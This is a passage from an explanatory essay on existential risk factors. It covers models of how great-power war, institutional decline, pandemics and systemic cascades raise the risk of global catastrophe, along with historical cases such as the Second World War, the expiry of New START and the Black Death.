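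Probabilities alone cannot distinguish the two cases. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, an exchange on an online forum, points out that if catastrophe is more likely given war, then war is also more likely given catastrophe. In the example, the chance of war is 20% overall but 30% given an existential catastrophe, because worlds with a war account for 2.4 of the 8 percentage points of catastrophe risk, yet this does not mean that extinction causes wars. A reply draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who understands causation in terms of what changes when someone manipulates something else. The 12% and the 7% must therefore be the chances of catastrophe if someone started or stopped the war without changing its background causes.

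The method of preventing the war matters too. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a guide from a careers advice organisation, mentions the view that nuclear arsenals have made great-power wars less likely, though they also increase how bad such a war could get. If an arms build-up halved the chance of war to 10% but raised the existential risk in a war from 12% to 17%, the total existential risk, with or without a war, would still be 8%.

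### Three routes from great-power conflict

A single figure for the effect of war rests on many unstated guesses about how the harm would come about. In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, Stephen Clare (posting as poppinfresh, 2022) tries to make these guesses explicit by tracing separate routes from conflict to existential catastrophe. He focuses on the United States, China, India and Russia.

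Even if no war breaks out, governments that expect one find it harder to cooperate on other dangers. In 2022, according to 80,000 Hours, China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in protest over Taiwan, and Russian delegates reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. Fear of a rival also makes governments more willing to take risks with new weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 but kept developing biological weapons for decades, and accidental releases from its laboratories killed dozens of people.

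Tension might also make the world safer in some ways. Countries that act independently are less likely to all make the same mistake, and rivals may build defences that protect against accidents as well as attacks. Clare is so unsure of the net effect that he leaves tension without war out of his numerical model. That is a serious gap, since great powers can spend decades in tension without fighting.

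On the second route, the war itself is the existential catastrophe. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, so a war that killed everyone would be more than 30 times as severe. Nuclear weapons could cause an existential catastrophe only if someone used them on a large scale, the smoke blocked enough sunlight to cause a severe nuclear winter, and the survivors died out or never recovered. Clare puts the chance that a large nuclear exchange causes a severe nuclear winter at about 5%, so the chance of all three is small.

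He worries more about weapons that nobody has invented yet. He splits that danger into three steps: someone develops the weapons, someone deploys them, and their use causes an existential catastrophe. He estimates the chance of each step for a century with a great-power war and for a century without one. In both cases he thinks development is more likely than not. He puts the chance of deployment at 30–70% with a war and 5–30% without, and the chance that deployment leads to existential catastrophe at 0.5–25% with a war and 0.1–15% without.

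Suppose the chance of development is 60% with or without a war. Suppose also that in a war, the chance of deployment is 50% and the chance that deployment leads to catastrophe is 6%, so the risk is 1.8%. Without a war, suppose those chances are 15% and 4%, so the risk is 0.36%. All these values lie within Clare's ranges. The war adds 1.44 percentage points rather than 1.8 because some of the risk exists in peacetime. If the chance of war is 20%, it adds about 0.3 percentage points by this route.

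Using other values from the same ranges would lead to very different results. The top of the range for catastrophe without a war is 150 times the bottom, and Clare expects some of his probabilities to change tenfold with more research. Future weapons still account for almost all of the 1–2% existential risk that he attributes to great-power war by 2100.

In the remaining route, a dictatorship that wins the war might use surveillance to make its rule permanent. Clare estimates a 1% chance that a worldwide totalitarian takeover follows a war, and a 1% chance that such a regime would be complete and permanent enough to count as existential, which gives 1 in 10,000 for each war. He counts a regime as existential only if values never vary again anywhere. His model therefore excludes regimes that fall short of this, though they could still be trajectory changes of the kind that concerns MacAskill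 and Assadi.

War could also leave the survivors exposed to a second disaster. Clare puts this risk at about 1 in 10,000 as well, citing Luisa Rodriguez's analysis of a catastrophe that leaves only 800,000 people. If they live in 80 groups that each have a 90% chance of dying out, the chance that every group dies out is about 1 in 4,600. But that figure treats the groups' fates as independent. If the same failed harvests or the same disease threatened all of them, the chance would be much higher, up to 90% if the groups lived or died together. Clare also estimates the chance of a second disaster from the historical record, in which humanity has not come close to extinction in the modern age. A war that left dangerous pathogens unguarded could raise that chance above the historical rate.

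Several of the academics Clare consulted objected that the model has no feedback loops, such as new weapons raising tension, which then speeds up work on more weapons. It also omits smaller states, which could build weapons of mass destruction or draw the great powers into a regional conflict, as happened in the Balkans before the First World War.

### When two disasters have to coincide

Ord is sceptical of stories in which one disaster combines with another, because two improbable, independent disasters will rarely coincide. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, suspects that people overrate such stories because each added detail makes them more vivid, even though it also makes them less probable.

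Ord uses climate change as an example. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming, and that it would make extinction from a natural pandemic ten times as likely. Ord puts the baseline extinction risk from natural pandemics at about 1 in 10,000 per century, so the chance of extreme warming would add only 0.0045 percentage points.

The effect is much greater if climate change worsens a larger risk. Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. He thinks even a typical amount of warming might strain governments and international relations enough to raise the biggest risks by about a tenth. For engineered pandemics alone, that would add a third of a percentage point, more than 70 times the effect through natural pandemics. This pathway doesn't require extreme events to coincide, because the warming is typical and the strain need not cause a disaster of its own.

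Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was only sketching combinations of numbers. He also said that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk think climate change is much more dangerous than he does, largely because of its indirect effects. His arithmetic gives good reason to doubt pathways that require two rare disasters, but less reason to dismiss a chronic problem that makes a large existential risk slightly worse.

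### How failing institutions weaken defences

Institutional breakdown is a chronic problem of this kind. A country may lose competent officials and independent courts over many years, or governments may stop keeping international agreements, without any single event that looks like a catastrophe. The model in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) helps show what such a decline could do.

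They treat extinction as the failure of three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to rebuild. Let c be the chance that a danger gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience. The probability of extinction from that danger is

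p = c × g × e.

Halving any one of the three probabilities also halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that people should ask which one they can halve the most times with their resources. As the cheap improvements to one layer run out, additional money does more good in another, so a large enough budget should go toward strengthening all three layers.

The same multiplication makes a general decline dangerous. Suppose c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, so that p is 0.1%. If institutional breakdown raises each of them by half, to 15%, 30% and 7.5%, p more than triples to 0.34%, even though every layer still works most of the time.

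Catastrophes are harder to prevent when nobody enforces the rules. An engineered pathogen may escape from a laboratory because inspectors have stopped visiting, or because the laboratory's managers no longer expect a court to hold them responsible. International agreements also prevent dangers that arise when each country gains from an activity that harms everyone, but they depend on governments trusting one another to comply.

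The success of a response depends on its speed, especially against dangers that spread. If cases of a disease double every four days, a government that acts 20 days later will face 32 times as many. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that cooperation is harder when communication is limited, when trust has fallen, or when countries cannot tell whether others are keeping an agreement. Institutional decline could cause all three.

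To recover, survivors need food at first, and later the skills and organisation to rebuild. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term capability risk for the permanent loss of some ability that a society needs in the long run. After such a loss, people might live on for hundreds or thousands of years in a society that could not adapt, until they met a danger that a more capable civilisation would easily have avoided.

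Institutional failure would raise some risks more than others. Even good emergency services could not keep the damage from a large asteroid local, so g is already close to 1. If institutional failure raised c and e by half but left g unchanged, the risk from asteroids would rise by a factor of 2.25 instead of 3.4.

Because all three layers depend on the same governments, multiplying their average failure rates underestimates the risk. Suppose governments are equally likely to be competent, in which case each layer fails 10% of the time, or incompetent, in which case each fails 30% of the time. An analyst who studied each layer separately would find an average failure rate of 20% and multiply the three rates to get 0.8%. The correct figure is the average of 0.1% and 2.7%, which is 1.4%. The formula accounts for this dependence because g and e are the chances of failure given that the earlier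 layers have already failed. The error comes from replacing them with ordinary averages.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the deadliest accident in aviation history to illustrate how one disaster can disable the defences against another. A terrorist attack at one airport had diverted planes to a second, where congestion kept controllers from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Two planes then collided on the runway. Similarly, a global catastrophe that humanity would otherwise survive could lead to extinction if another followed before people had restored their defences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also list regional wars and bad global governance as risk factors, since both hinder the cooperation that many defences need.

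Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have no data on how much a given decline in governance would change c, g or e, and they leave out interactions between the layers. For example, traffic restrictions during a pandemic might strengthen the response but slow research on a treatment. Their model also covers only extinction, so it omits the chance that a collapse of courts and parliaments leads to permanent tyranny.

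### Whether everything is a risk factor

Almost any social problem affects how well people cooperate or govern themselves, so almost any could qualify as a risk factor. Ord calls the idea "a dangerous observation" for this reason. He fears that people who care about existential risk will drift into general work that everyone already considers important, and neglect specific dangers that hardly anyone is working on. Arden Koehler, his other interviewer, suggests they may also persuade themselves that whatever they already enjoy doing reduces existential risk.

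The measure offers some protection because it reflects the size of a contribution, not merely its existence. But a large factor can still be a poor choice to work on. Suppose that giving the whole world the best achievable education would reduce existential risk by one percentage point, and that a charity can bring about one hundred-thousandth of that improvement, removing 0.00001 points. Another charity that removed 1% of a direct risk of 0.1% would remove 0.001 points, a hundred times as much.

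This objection is about discipline, and it has force as long as most of the contributions are unmeasured. But it does not justify assuming that anything missing from the list of direct risks contributes nothing.

### Where a factor ends and a risk begins

Another objection is that the distinction between existential risks and risk factors is unstable. Climate change might be a risk, if it could make the Earth unable to support complex societies, or a factor, if it would only make people more vulnerable to something else. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* describes a hypothetical pandemic that kills much of humanity, followed by a war that destroys civilisation for good. People usually class pandemics as risks and wars as factors, but here the war seems to be the existential risk merely because it came last.

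The reply in that exchange is that the label depends on the task. Someone who works on biological weapons treats great-power conflict as an outside factor, while for someone trying to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, bioterrorism is an outside factor. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues likewise find no clear line between a capability risk and an event that damages a society's abilities without threatening extinction.

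Ord's measure works despite this vagueness because it compares the total risk with and without the pandemic, a difference that includes both the deaths the pandemic causes directly and everything it leads to. The vagueness is a bigger problem for the argument for setting lesser risks aside, which relies on the premise that a disaster "does not directly cause" an existential catastrophe. If the truth of that premise depends on where someone chooses to divide a chain of events, we cannot use it to determine whether the disaster matters.

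### Factors that overlap

Adding the contributions of several factors does not give a meaningful total. Suppose one percentage point of existential risk arises only if a great-power war and a collapse of international institutions both happen. Preventing either would remove the whole percentage point, so each contributes one point, but preventing both would still remove only one.

Measuring each factor's contribution separately can also understate their combined effect. Suppose both factors are certain to occur, and either is enough to produce that point of risk. Preventing only one would not reduce the risk, so each has a measured contribution of zero, even though preventing both would remove the full point. Someone who assessed the factors one by one and discarded those with no measured contribution would discard both.

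It is also a mistake to add a factor's contribution to the direct risks it works through. In the earlier example, the percentage point that war contributes is already part of the 8% total, just as deaths from smoking are already part of the figures for lung cancer. Ord accepts all this and defines each contribution as the effect of removing one factor while everything else stays the same. That is the right comparison for someone choosing a single next step, but a government planning several measures has to estimate their combined effect.

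### Blocking the pathway instead

The size of a contribution also doesn't show how easy it is to reduce. 80,000 Hours describes a pathway in which a great power that is losing a war releases a highly contagious biological weapon. Diplomats could block this pathway by preventing the war, but stricter controls on dangerous pathogens could also block it, whatever the state of international relations. There are more concrete proposals for controlling pathogens than for preventing war.

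Suppose that pathogens account for 0.6 of the one point that war contributes in the earlier example. Controls that halved this danger would reduce the risk by 0.3 points without making war any less likely, and would also reduce the danger of accidents in peacetime. Halving the chance of war would reduce the risk by 0.5 points. The controls would be the better investment if they cost a tenth as much. Once they were in place, war would contribute only 0.7 points, so the case for preventing war on grounds of existential risk would be weaker.

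The 80,000 Hours guide guesses that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a catastrophe from biotechnology, by the same amount. The guide lists five dangers that conflict makes worse: conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI and future technologies. Even if all five were equally large and came entirely from conflict, working on conflict would bring five times the benefit of working on one of them but take ten times the effort. If conflict were only three times harder to reduce, working on it would do more good for the same effort. The guide warns that its guess could easily be wrong.

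Some of the reasons for the guess are solid. About 13,000 people in the US government, think tanks and universities already work on the most relevant issues, by the guide's very rough count. Experts disagree about basic questions, including when deterrence works, so a well-meant policy could make war more likely. In Clare's example, a great power that cuts its military budget to ease tension might make war less likely, but it might also make a worse regime more likely to win if war comes anyway.

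Blocking particular pathways is also limited, because someone has to know what they are. Stricter control of pathogens gives no protection against a weapon that nobody has thought of, and in Clare's model weapons still to be invented account for nearly all the risk. Preventing a war, by contrast, removes every danger it would have created, including those nobody foresaw.

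## The historical record of wars, pandemics and collapses

Clare is concerned about weapons that nobody has invented yet. The Second World War offers a precedent because it produced the atomic bomb, so it is a good place to look for evidence of how a lesser disaster changes later risks.

### The Second World War and the atomic bomb

The Second World War lasted from 1939 to 1945 and killed about 66 million people, according to 80,000 Hours. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had split uranium atoms in Berlin in December 1938, nine months before the war began. Physicists who had fled fascist Europe feared that Germany would turn the discovery into a weapon, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. The US Army took charge of the research in 1942. Its Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion, employed more than 100,000 people and tested the first bomb in July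 1945. Germany had surrendered by then without coming close to building a bomb, but the project continued, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace near the North Pole. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters armed with nuclear weapons took off to protect it. The pilot found his way out before the fighters met.

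If some government would eventually have built an atomic bomb even in peacetime, the Second World War only made it happen sooner and shaped the circumstances. The United States developed the bomb in secret and finished it just as its alliance with the Soviet Union was breaking down. A bomb developed in peacetime might have come under international controls from the start, or it might have spread to several governments that had never seen what it does to a city.

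### Ukraine and the end of New START

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a smaller war with a more direct link to nuclear danger. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 update to his book, Ord judges that it brought the nuclear powers substantially closer to nuclear war, though not as close as in 1962. Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy head of NATO, believes that Vladimir Putin considered using a nuclear weapon in late 2022. According to Glavcom's *Ядерна зброя втрачає силу стримування* (2026), she argues that Russian officers doubted it would be much use militarily and that the leaders of China and India spoke out against using it.

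In November 2024, Russia loosened its conditions for nuclear use to cover a conventional attack that threatens the territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. Ukraine nevertheless attacked the bases of Russia's strategic bombers in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. OBOZ.UA's *"Сигнал" для Заходу* (2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, concludes that Ukrainian strikes inside Russia have not made nuclear use more likely. That conclusion concerns deliberate use, and an accident could still widen the war. Newsbomb's *Ρώσος πρέσβης στον ΟΑΣΕ* (2026) cites Polish prosecutors as saying that three Russian missiles hit Poland, a NATO member, in November 2026.

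The effect on arms control is easier to trace. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and let each inspect the other's sites. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not admit American inspectors while NATO countries sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits, but Russia stopped the required data exchanges, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

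A pandemic interrupted the checks on the two largest nuclear arsenals, and a war then kept those checks from restarting. This is a documented case of one disaster weakening the defences against another, although nobody knows how much it changed the chance of nuclear war.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. The next day, the Kremlin said both sides saw the need to start talks as soon as possible (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). In late September its spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (Dave DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable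 and did not mention negotiations on a treaty (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

According to OBOZ.UA, Russia had 1,796 deployed warheads in January 2026, 78 more than a year earlier and the most since 2017. Russia may still have been within the treaty's limit of 1,550, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. The increase came before the treaty expired, so the expiry did not cause it.

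New START might have ended even without the war. The first Trump administration intended to let it lapse in 2021, and although the Biden administration extended it, the treaty allowed no further extension. The United States now wants any new agreement to include China, which refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. The war most clearly contributed by ending any prospect of restoring inspections and making a replacement harder to negotiate. It also had at least one useful effect, because Russian and American officials at peace talks in Abu Dhabi agreed to reopen a high-level military channel that had been closed since 2021.

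### Covid-19

Covid-19 has killed more than 25 million people by Ord's figure, about 0.3% of humanity. He does not consider it an existential risk, but he thinks it revealed a lot about how people would handle one. He had expected a clear and present danger to unite humanity. It did for a few months, but then people divided along the usual national and political lines. The World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also performed worse than he had expected. One explanation he has heard is that they lost skills they had not needed for decades.

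The pandemic also led to much faster vaccine development. Developing a vaccine had typically taken decades, and experts expected one for Covid-19 to take at least two years, but several were ready within a year. This was partly due to earlier outbreaks, since researchers had studied related coronaviruses after SARS appeared in 2002 and MERS in 2012. In a much worse pandemic, faster vaccines would shorten the time people had to protect themselves by other means.

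Ord calls the Covid-19 pandemic a warning shot that produced a weak response. Spending on defence against future pandemics was disappointing from the start in Britain and even worse in the United States, whereas specialists had expected governments to overspend for a while and then lose interest. Scientists also continued to make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, even though credible investigations are about evenly split on whether Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory.

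It is therefore unclear whether Covid-19 raised or lowered existential risk. Anyone can verify that vaccines were developed faster, but Ord's account of the institutions is an informed impression, and some of the weakness he describes existed before 2020. A pandemic can give people a chance to repair the weaknesses it exposes, but it can also create new ones by destroying trust in public health agencies.

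### The Black Death and the Late Bronze Age collapse

The Black Death did far more damage in proportion to the population. From 1347 to 1351 it killed between a quarter and half of all Europeans, and overall it killed about a tenth of the world's population. That meets the usual definition of a global catastrophe.

Europe's main institutions survived the plague, including the Church, the monarchies and the universities. Emperor Charles IV founded a university in Prague in 1348. In 1351 the English Parliament tried to hold down the wages of the surviving workers, and within a few years England and France were fighting the Hundred Years' War again. The social effects were terrible, and included massacres of Jews, whom their neighbours blamed for the plague. Europe's population took about two centuries to recover.

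One reason for this resilience is that the plague killed people but left fields, tools and buildings intact. Most villages also grew their own food, so deaths in a distant port did not stop the harvest. The Black Death is therefore good evidence that a largely rural society can lose a third of its people and keep its institutions, but weaker evidence that cities dependent on electricity and imported food could do the same.

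Societies that depend on one another can decline together. Between about 1200 and 1150 BC, Mycenaean Greece and the Hittite empire in what is now Turkey fell, and Egypt and Assyria grew much weaker. Historians still disagree about the causes, but there is evidence of drought, famine, earthquakes, internal revolts and attacks by groups whom the Egyptians described as coming from the sea.

These stresses could have made one another worse. Some researchers treat the collapse as an early case of synchronous failure, in which several stresses combine into one crisis. Rulers needed tin from far away to make bronze, and the Hittites had survived famines while they could import grain from Egypt. A drought could push hungry people into raiding, the raids could cut the sea routes that brought grain and metal, and a palace without either could no longer pay its soldiers. This sequence is plausible,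 but the surviving evidence is too sparse to establish which stress came first or whether removing one would have saved the palaces.

The Greeks lost the use of writing for about four centuries. Roman's *Theories and Models* quotes Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. A society can collapse in this sense while most of its people survive. Some Greeks may have been better off, since farmers no longer had to support a palace. Luke Kemp's chapter in *How Worlds Collapse* links fragility to inequality and to elites that extract wealth from everyone else. On that view, the organisation that makes a society impressive may also make it likely to fall.

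### The case for resilience

No disaster in recorded history has ended humanity, and the worst-hit regions eventually recovered. Even Hiroshima regained its former population within roughly a decade of the atomic bombing, which killed about 140,000 people and damaged 90% of the buildings.

Luisa Rodriguez assesses whether a much larger disaster would lead to human extinction within about a generation. She considers a worldwide collapse in which nearly all industrial farming, power, transport and effective government fail for more than six months.

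| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez expects leftover food and supplies to last some of the survivors between one and ten years, giving them time to learn to farm, fish or hunt. Learning these skills could be difficult. When the Franklin expedition became stranded in the Arctic, more than 100 well-equipped men died because they did not know how to hunt there, though the local Inuit lived well in the same area. But one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers, and she expects at least a tenth of them to have what they need to carry on.

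Her other main argument, which Clare's estimate also uses, is that separate groups of survivors would rarely all die out. If 8 million people were left in 800 groups of 10,000, each with an independent 99% chance of dying out, the chance of all 800 dying out would be about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it would be 45%, but Rodriguez doubts that such large groups would each face so high a risk. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

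Rodriguez's estimates exclude a second catastrophe, centuries of stagnation and a permanent dystopia, so they cover only part of existential risk. Haydn Belfield, who also contributed a chapter to *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though he does not rule them out. He thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the world that recovered. We cannot answer that question from Rodriguez's estimates or from the recovery of Europe's population after the Black Death.

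### Whether the past is a good guide

The main reply to the case for resilience is that earlier societies had neither today's weapons nor today's dependence on global trade. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in the journal *Nature Food* in 2022 that a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. That would far exceed any death toll in the historical record but still leave about three billion people alive, many more than in Rodriguez's second case. So the possible death toll is a weak objection to her view that extinction would be unlikely. It matters more for whether the survivors could rebuild and withstand another disaster.

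Dependence on trade is a more serious problem. Some researchers, including Lewis Dartnell, who advised Rodriguez on her study, think that losing half the population or even less could cause civilisation to collapse, because industries everywhere rely on parts and materials from abroad. Rodriguez disagrees because she thinks four billion people would probably keep critical systems running somewhere. Most of the experts she spoke to agreed with her. The historical cases cannot settle the dispute, because no global industrial economy has ever lost half its people.

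Past recoveries also relied on outsiders. When the Greeks began to write again in the eighth century BC, they adapted the alphabet of the Phoenicians, whose cities had come through the collapse in better condition. Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan. If every region collapsed at once, none could recover by borrowing from the others. Survivors might also lack some of the resources that earlier generations used, such as coal near the surface. But they would inherit books, machines and scrap metal that nobody had in 1150 BC.

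### A record that only survivors can read

Humanity survived the four disasters above that have ended, but that is very little evidence about the extinction risk. If each had carried a 50% chance of extinction, humanity would still have had a 1 in 16 chance of surviving all four. Humanity would have to survive about 300 disasters in a row before a 1% risk per disaster looked doubtful by the usual statistical standard. There have not been 300 comparable disasters, and of the four, only Covid-19 began in a world that already had nuclear weapons.

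The long peace between great powers is similarly hard to interpret. 80,000 Hours counts about two great-power wars per century over the past 500 years, or a 2% chance each year. At that rate, there was a 20% chance of getting through the 80 years since 1945 without one. If the true rate had fallen to 0.5% a year, the chance would have been 67%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now be about 77% confident in the lower one, which leaves about a 23% chance that the rate never fell and the long peace was luck.

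Observer selection is a further problem. Nobody can look back on a history in which humanity died out, so historians would find a record of survival whether past disasters had posed little threat to humanity's survival or had nearly killed everyone.

Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. In an example from John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad and all the marksmen miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, survival may be evidence that the danger was low, even though it is the only outcome anyone could observe. Others argue that observing survival cannot support one estimate of the risk over another, because any observer would have seen the same thing.

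Observer selection distorts the record much less for disasters that leave many survivors. Suppose there was a 50% chance of a nuclear war that would have left 4 billion people alive today instead of 8 billion. Two-thirds of the people across the two possible histories would live in the one without a war. If each person counts equally, the past therefore looks somewhat safer than it was, but the danger is still visible. A disaster that killed half the world would have left billions of people to record it, so the absence of one is useful evidence about the risk. Close calls like the one in 1962 are useful for the same reason.

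### When a disaster makes the world safer

Some disasters prompt people to build defences. In 1377, after repeated outbreaks of plague, the city of Ragusa (now Dubrovnik) began making travellers from infected places wait a month before entering. Other ports adopted similar rules, and quarantine is still one of the main defences against a new disease. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders and agreed to stop most nuclear tests.

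Reducing a danger can take much longer. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* says the declaration helped prepare the way for a 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of missiles and a 1991 treaty that sharply cut long-range weapons. These agreements came four decades after Hiroshima, and the arsenals grew for most of that time. The leaders in Shenzhen repeated the 1985 sentence but have not yet begun negotiating cuts.

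A disaster could also reduce existential risk by slowing the development of dangerous technology. Modern cases give this little support: the Second World War accelerated work on the atomic bomb, and risky research on viruses continued after Covid-19. Even if a disaster did cause a delay, it might not help. If a war set back all technology by 20 years, defences against existing dangers would also arrive 20 years late. If those dangers carry an extinction risk of 0.05% a year, the delay would add about one percentage point of risk. It would make humanity safer only if the extra time to prepare reduced the risk from new technology by more than that.

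None of this is a reason to welcome a disaster, because people can often learn the same lesson from events that do less harm. For example, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line after the Cuban missile crisis, which killed very few people.

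## Studies of how smaller disruptions combine in a connected world

Because countries now depend on one another so much, history is a limited guide to how damage would spread today. Researchers who study complex systems, such as food supply or global finance, instead examine how the parts of a system affect one another and when a small failure in one part can bring down the rest.

In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) combine this research with work on worst-case outcomes. They study global catastrophe, including extinction and worldwide collapse. They avoid the term "existential risk" because using it requires judging which outcomes are as bad as extinction.

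### Hazards and vulnerability

A hazard is an event or process that could start a catastrophe, such as a new virus or a volcanic eruption. Vulnerability determines how large a catastrophe the hazard would cause. A moderate eruption, for example, is much more dangerous if ports, cables and pipelines are crowded near the volcano. Arnscheidt and colleagues complain that early research often treated risk and hazard as the same thing.

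In these studies, amplification is the process by which damage grows beyond the direct impact. In March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* got stuck in the Suez Canal, and the blockage cost billions of dollars in lost trade. People's responses can also amplify a shock. When food prices jump, some governments restrict exports to protect their own citizens, which usually pushes prices up further and gives other governments a reason to do the same.

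This is a destabilising feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change. Resilience depends on stabilising feedbacks, which work against a change, as when high prices lead farmers to plant more. Arnscheidt and colleagues picture society as a ball in a valley. After a small push the ball rolls back, but a big enough push sends it over the ridge into another valley, which could represent a worldwide collapse. If the valley gradually becomes shallower, nothing may seem to have changed until a push that would once have been harmless sends the ball over. They call this picture vastly oversimplified. Damage can also grow without a tipping point.

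The last part of their framework is latent risk, which stays dormant until conditions change. For example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, but it would also create a latent risk, because temperatures would rise very quickly if a war or economic collapse stopped the spraying.

In these terms, a disaster that humanity survives can still create a new hazard, leave people more vulnerable or activate a latent risk.

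### Connections that protect and connections that spread failure

Arnscheidt and colleagues think the world has become more vulnerable to catastrophe for three reasons. Countries are more connected, with air passengers rising from 2 billion a year in 2000 to 4 billion in 2019. There is less diversity, since most food comes from a few staple crops, and a few companies and countries dominate its production. Most people also now depend on technology such as manufactured fertiliser to survive.

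Each of these trends also has benefits. A country with a bad harvest can import grain, so trade protects it against local shocks. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment to show how connections can protect against small failures and still spread large ones. Tying together 100 ladders that are leaning against a wall makes each one less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do.

Suppose each of 100 loose ladders has an independent 5% chance of falling in a year, while tied ladders have a 1% chance of all falling together. Tying them cuts the expected number of falls from five to one, but raises the chance of losing all 100 from practically zero to 1%. Tying is better for preventing ordinary accidents, but worse if all that matters is that a few ladders remain standing. Protecting people against lesser disasters can therefore make the worst ones more likely, although often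 the same measure helps with both.

In 2010, Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues published a model showing that connected systems can fail suddenly. It was inspired by a 2003 blackout in Italy, in which power stations and the communication network that controlled them disabled each other. The simplest version has two networks with random links, and every node in one depends on a partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main part of its own network.

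Let k be the average number of links per node, p the share of nodes that survive an initial failure in one network, and S the share still working once the damage has finished spreading. For a single network,

S = p(1 − e^(−kS)),

and for two networks that depend on each other,

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))².

The term in brackets is the chance that a node has a link to the part that still works. It is squared in the second equation because both the node and its partner need such a link. With an average of four links per node, the equations give these results:

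| Share of nodes that fail at first | Still working, single network | Still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | Practically none |

With two dependent networks, one more percentage point of initial damage turns the loss of most of the system into the loss of all of it. Someone who had seen only failures of up to 20% would have had little warning of this total loss.

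The model does not include engineers repairing stations or rerouting traffic, or the effects of failures on people, and real networks are not random. Italy had its power back within about a day, so even the total failure of a network can fall far short of a lasting collapse of society.

### Synchronous failure and polycrisis

Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Synchronous failure*, try to explain how crises in several systems combine into a global one. They identify three patterns:

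- **Long fuse, big bang:** pressure builds slowly for years and then causes a sudden change.
- **Simultaneous stresses:** several pressures, each of them bearable alone, affect a system at the same time.
- **Ramifying cascade:** a failure in one system spreads through its connections to others.

Their case studies are the financial, energy and food crises of 2008 and 2009. Risky mortgage lending had built up for years before the American housing market fell, which fits the first pattern. Poor countries that imported fuel and grain faced high prices for both at once, which fits the second. Losses on American mortgages spread to banks, trade and jobs around the world, which fits the third. Governments rescued the banks, and the world economy was growing again by 2010. The case is good evidence that a crisis can spread from one system to another, but weak evidence that such a crisis could permanently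 end industrial society.

Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2023), in *Global Polycrisis*, define a polycrisis as the "causal entanglement of global crises in ways that significantly degrade humanity's prospects". This is narrower than the way many people use the word, which is for any period when a lot is going wrong. An earthquake and a banking crisis in the same month are not a polycrisis if neither affects the other. But prospects can become significantly worse without any risk of extinction, so a polycrisis need not be close to existential.

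A later report for the financial industry, *Global Systemic Stresses* by Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025), distinguishes slow stresses from fast triggers. For example, drought is a stress that makes a forest more flammable, and lightning is the trigger that starts the fire. The report identifies 14 global stresses, including climate heating, economic inequality, the decay of political institutions and the spread of AI. One stress can weaken several systems, so crises in those systems may happen at the same time.

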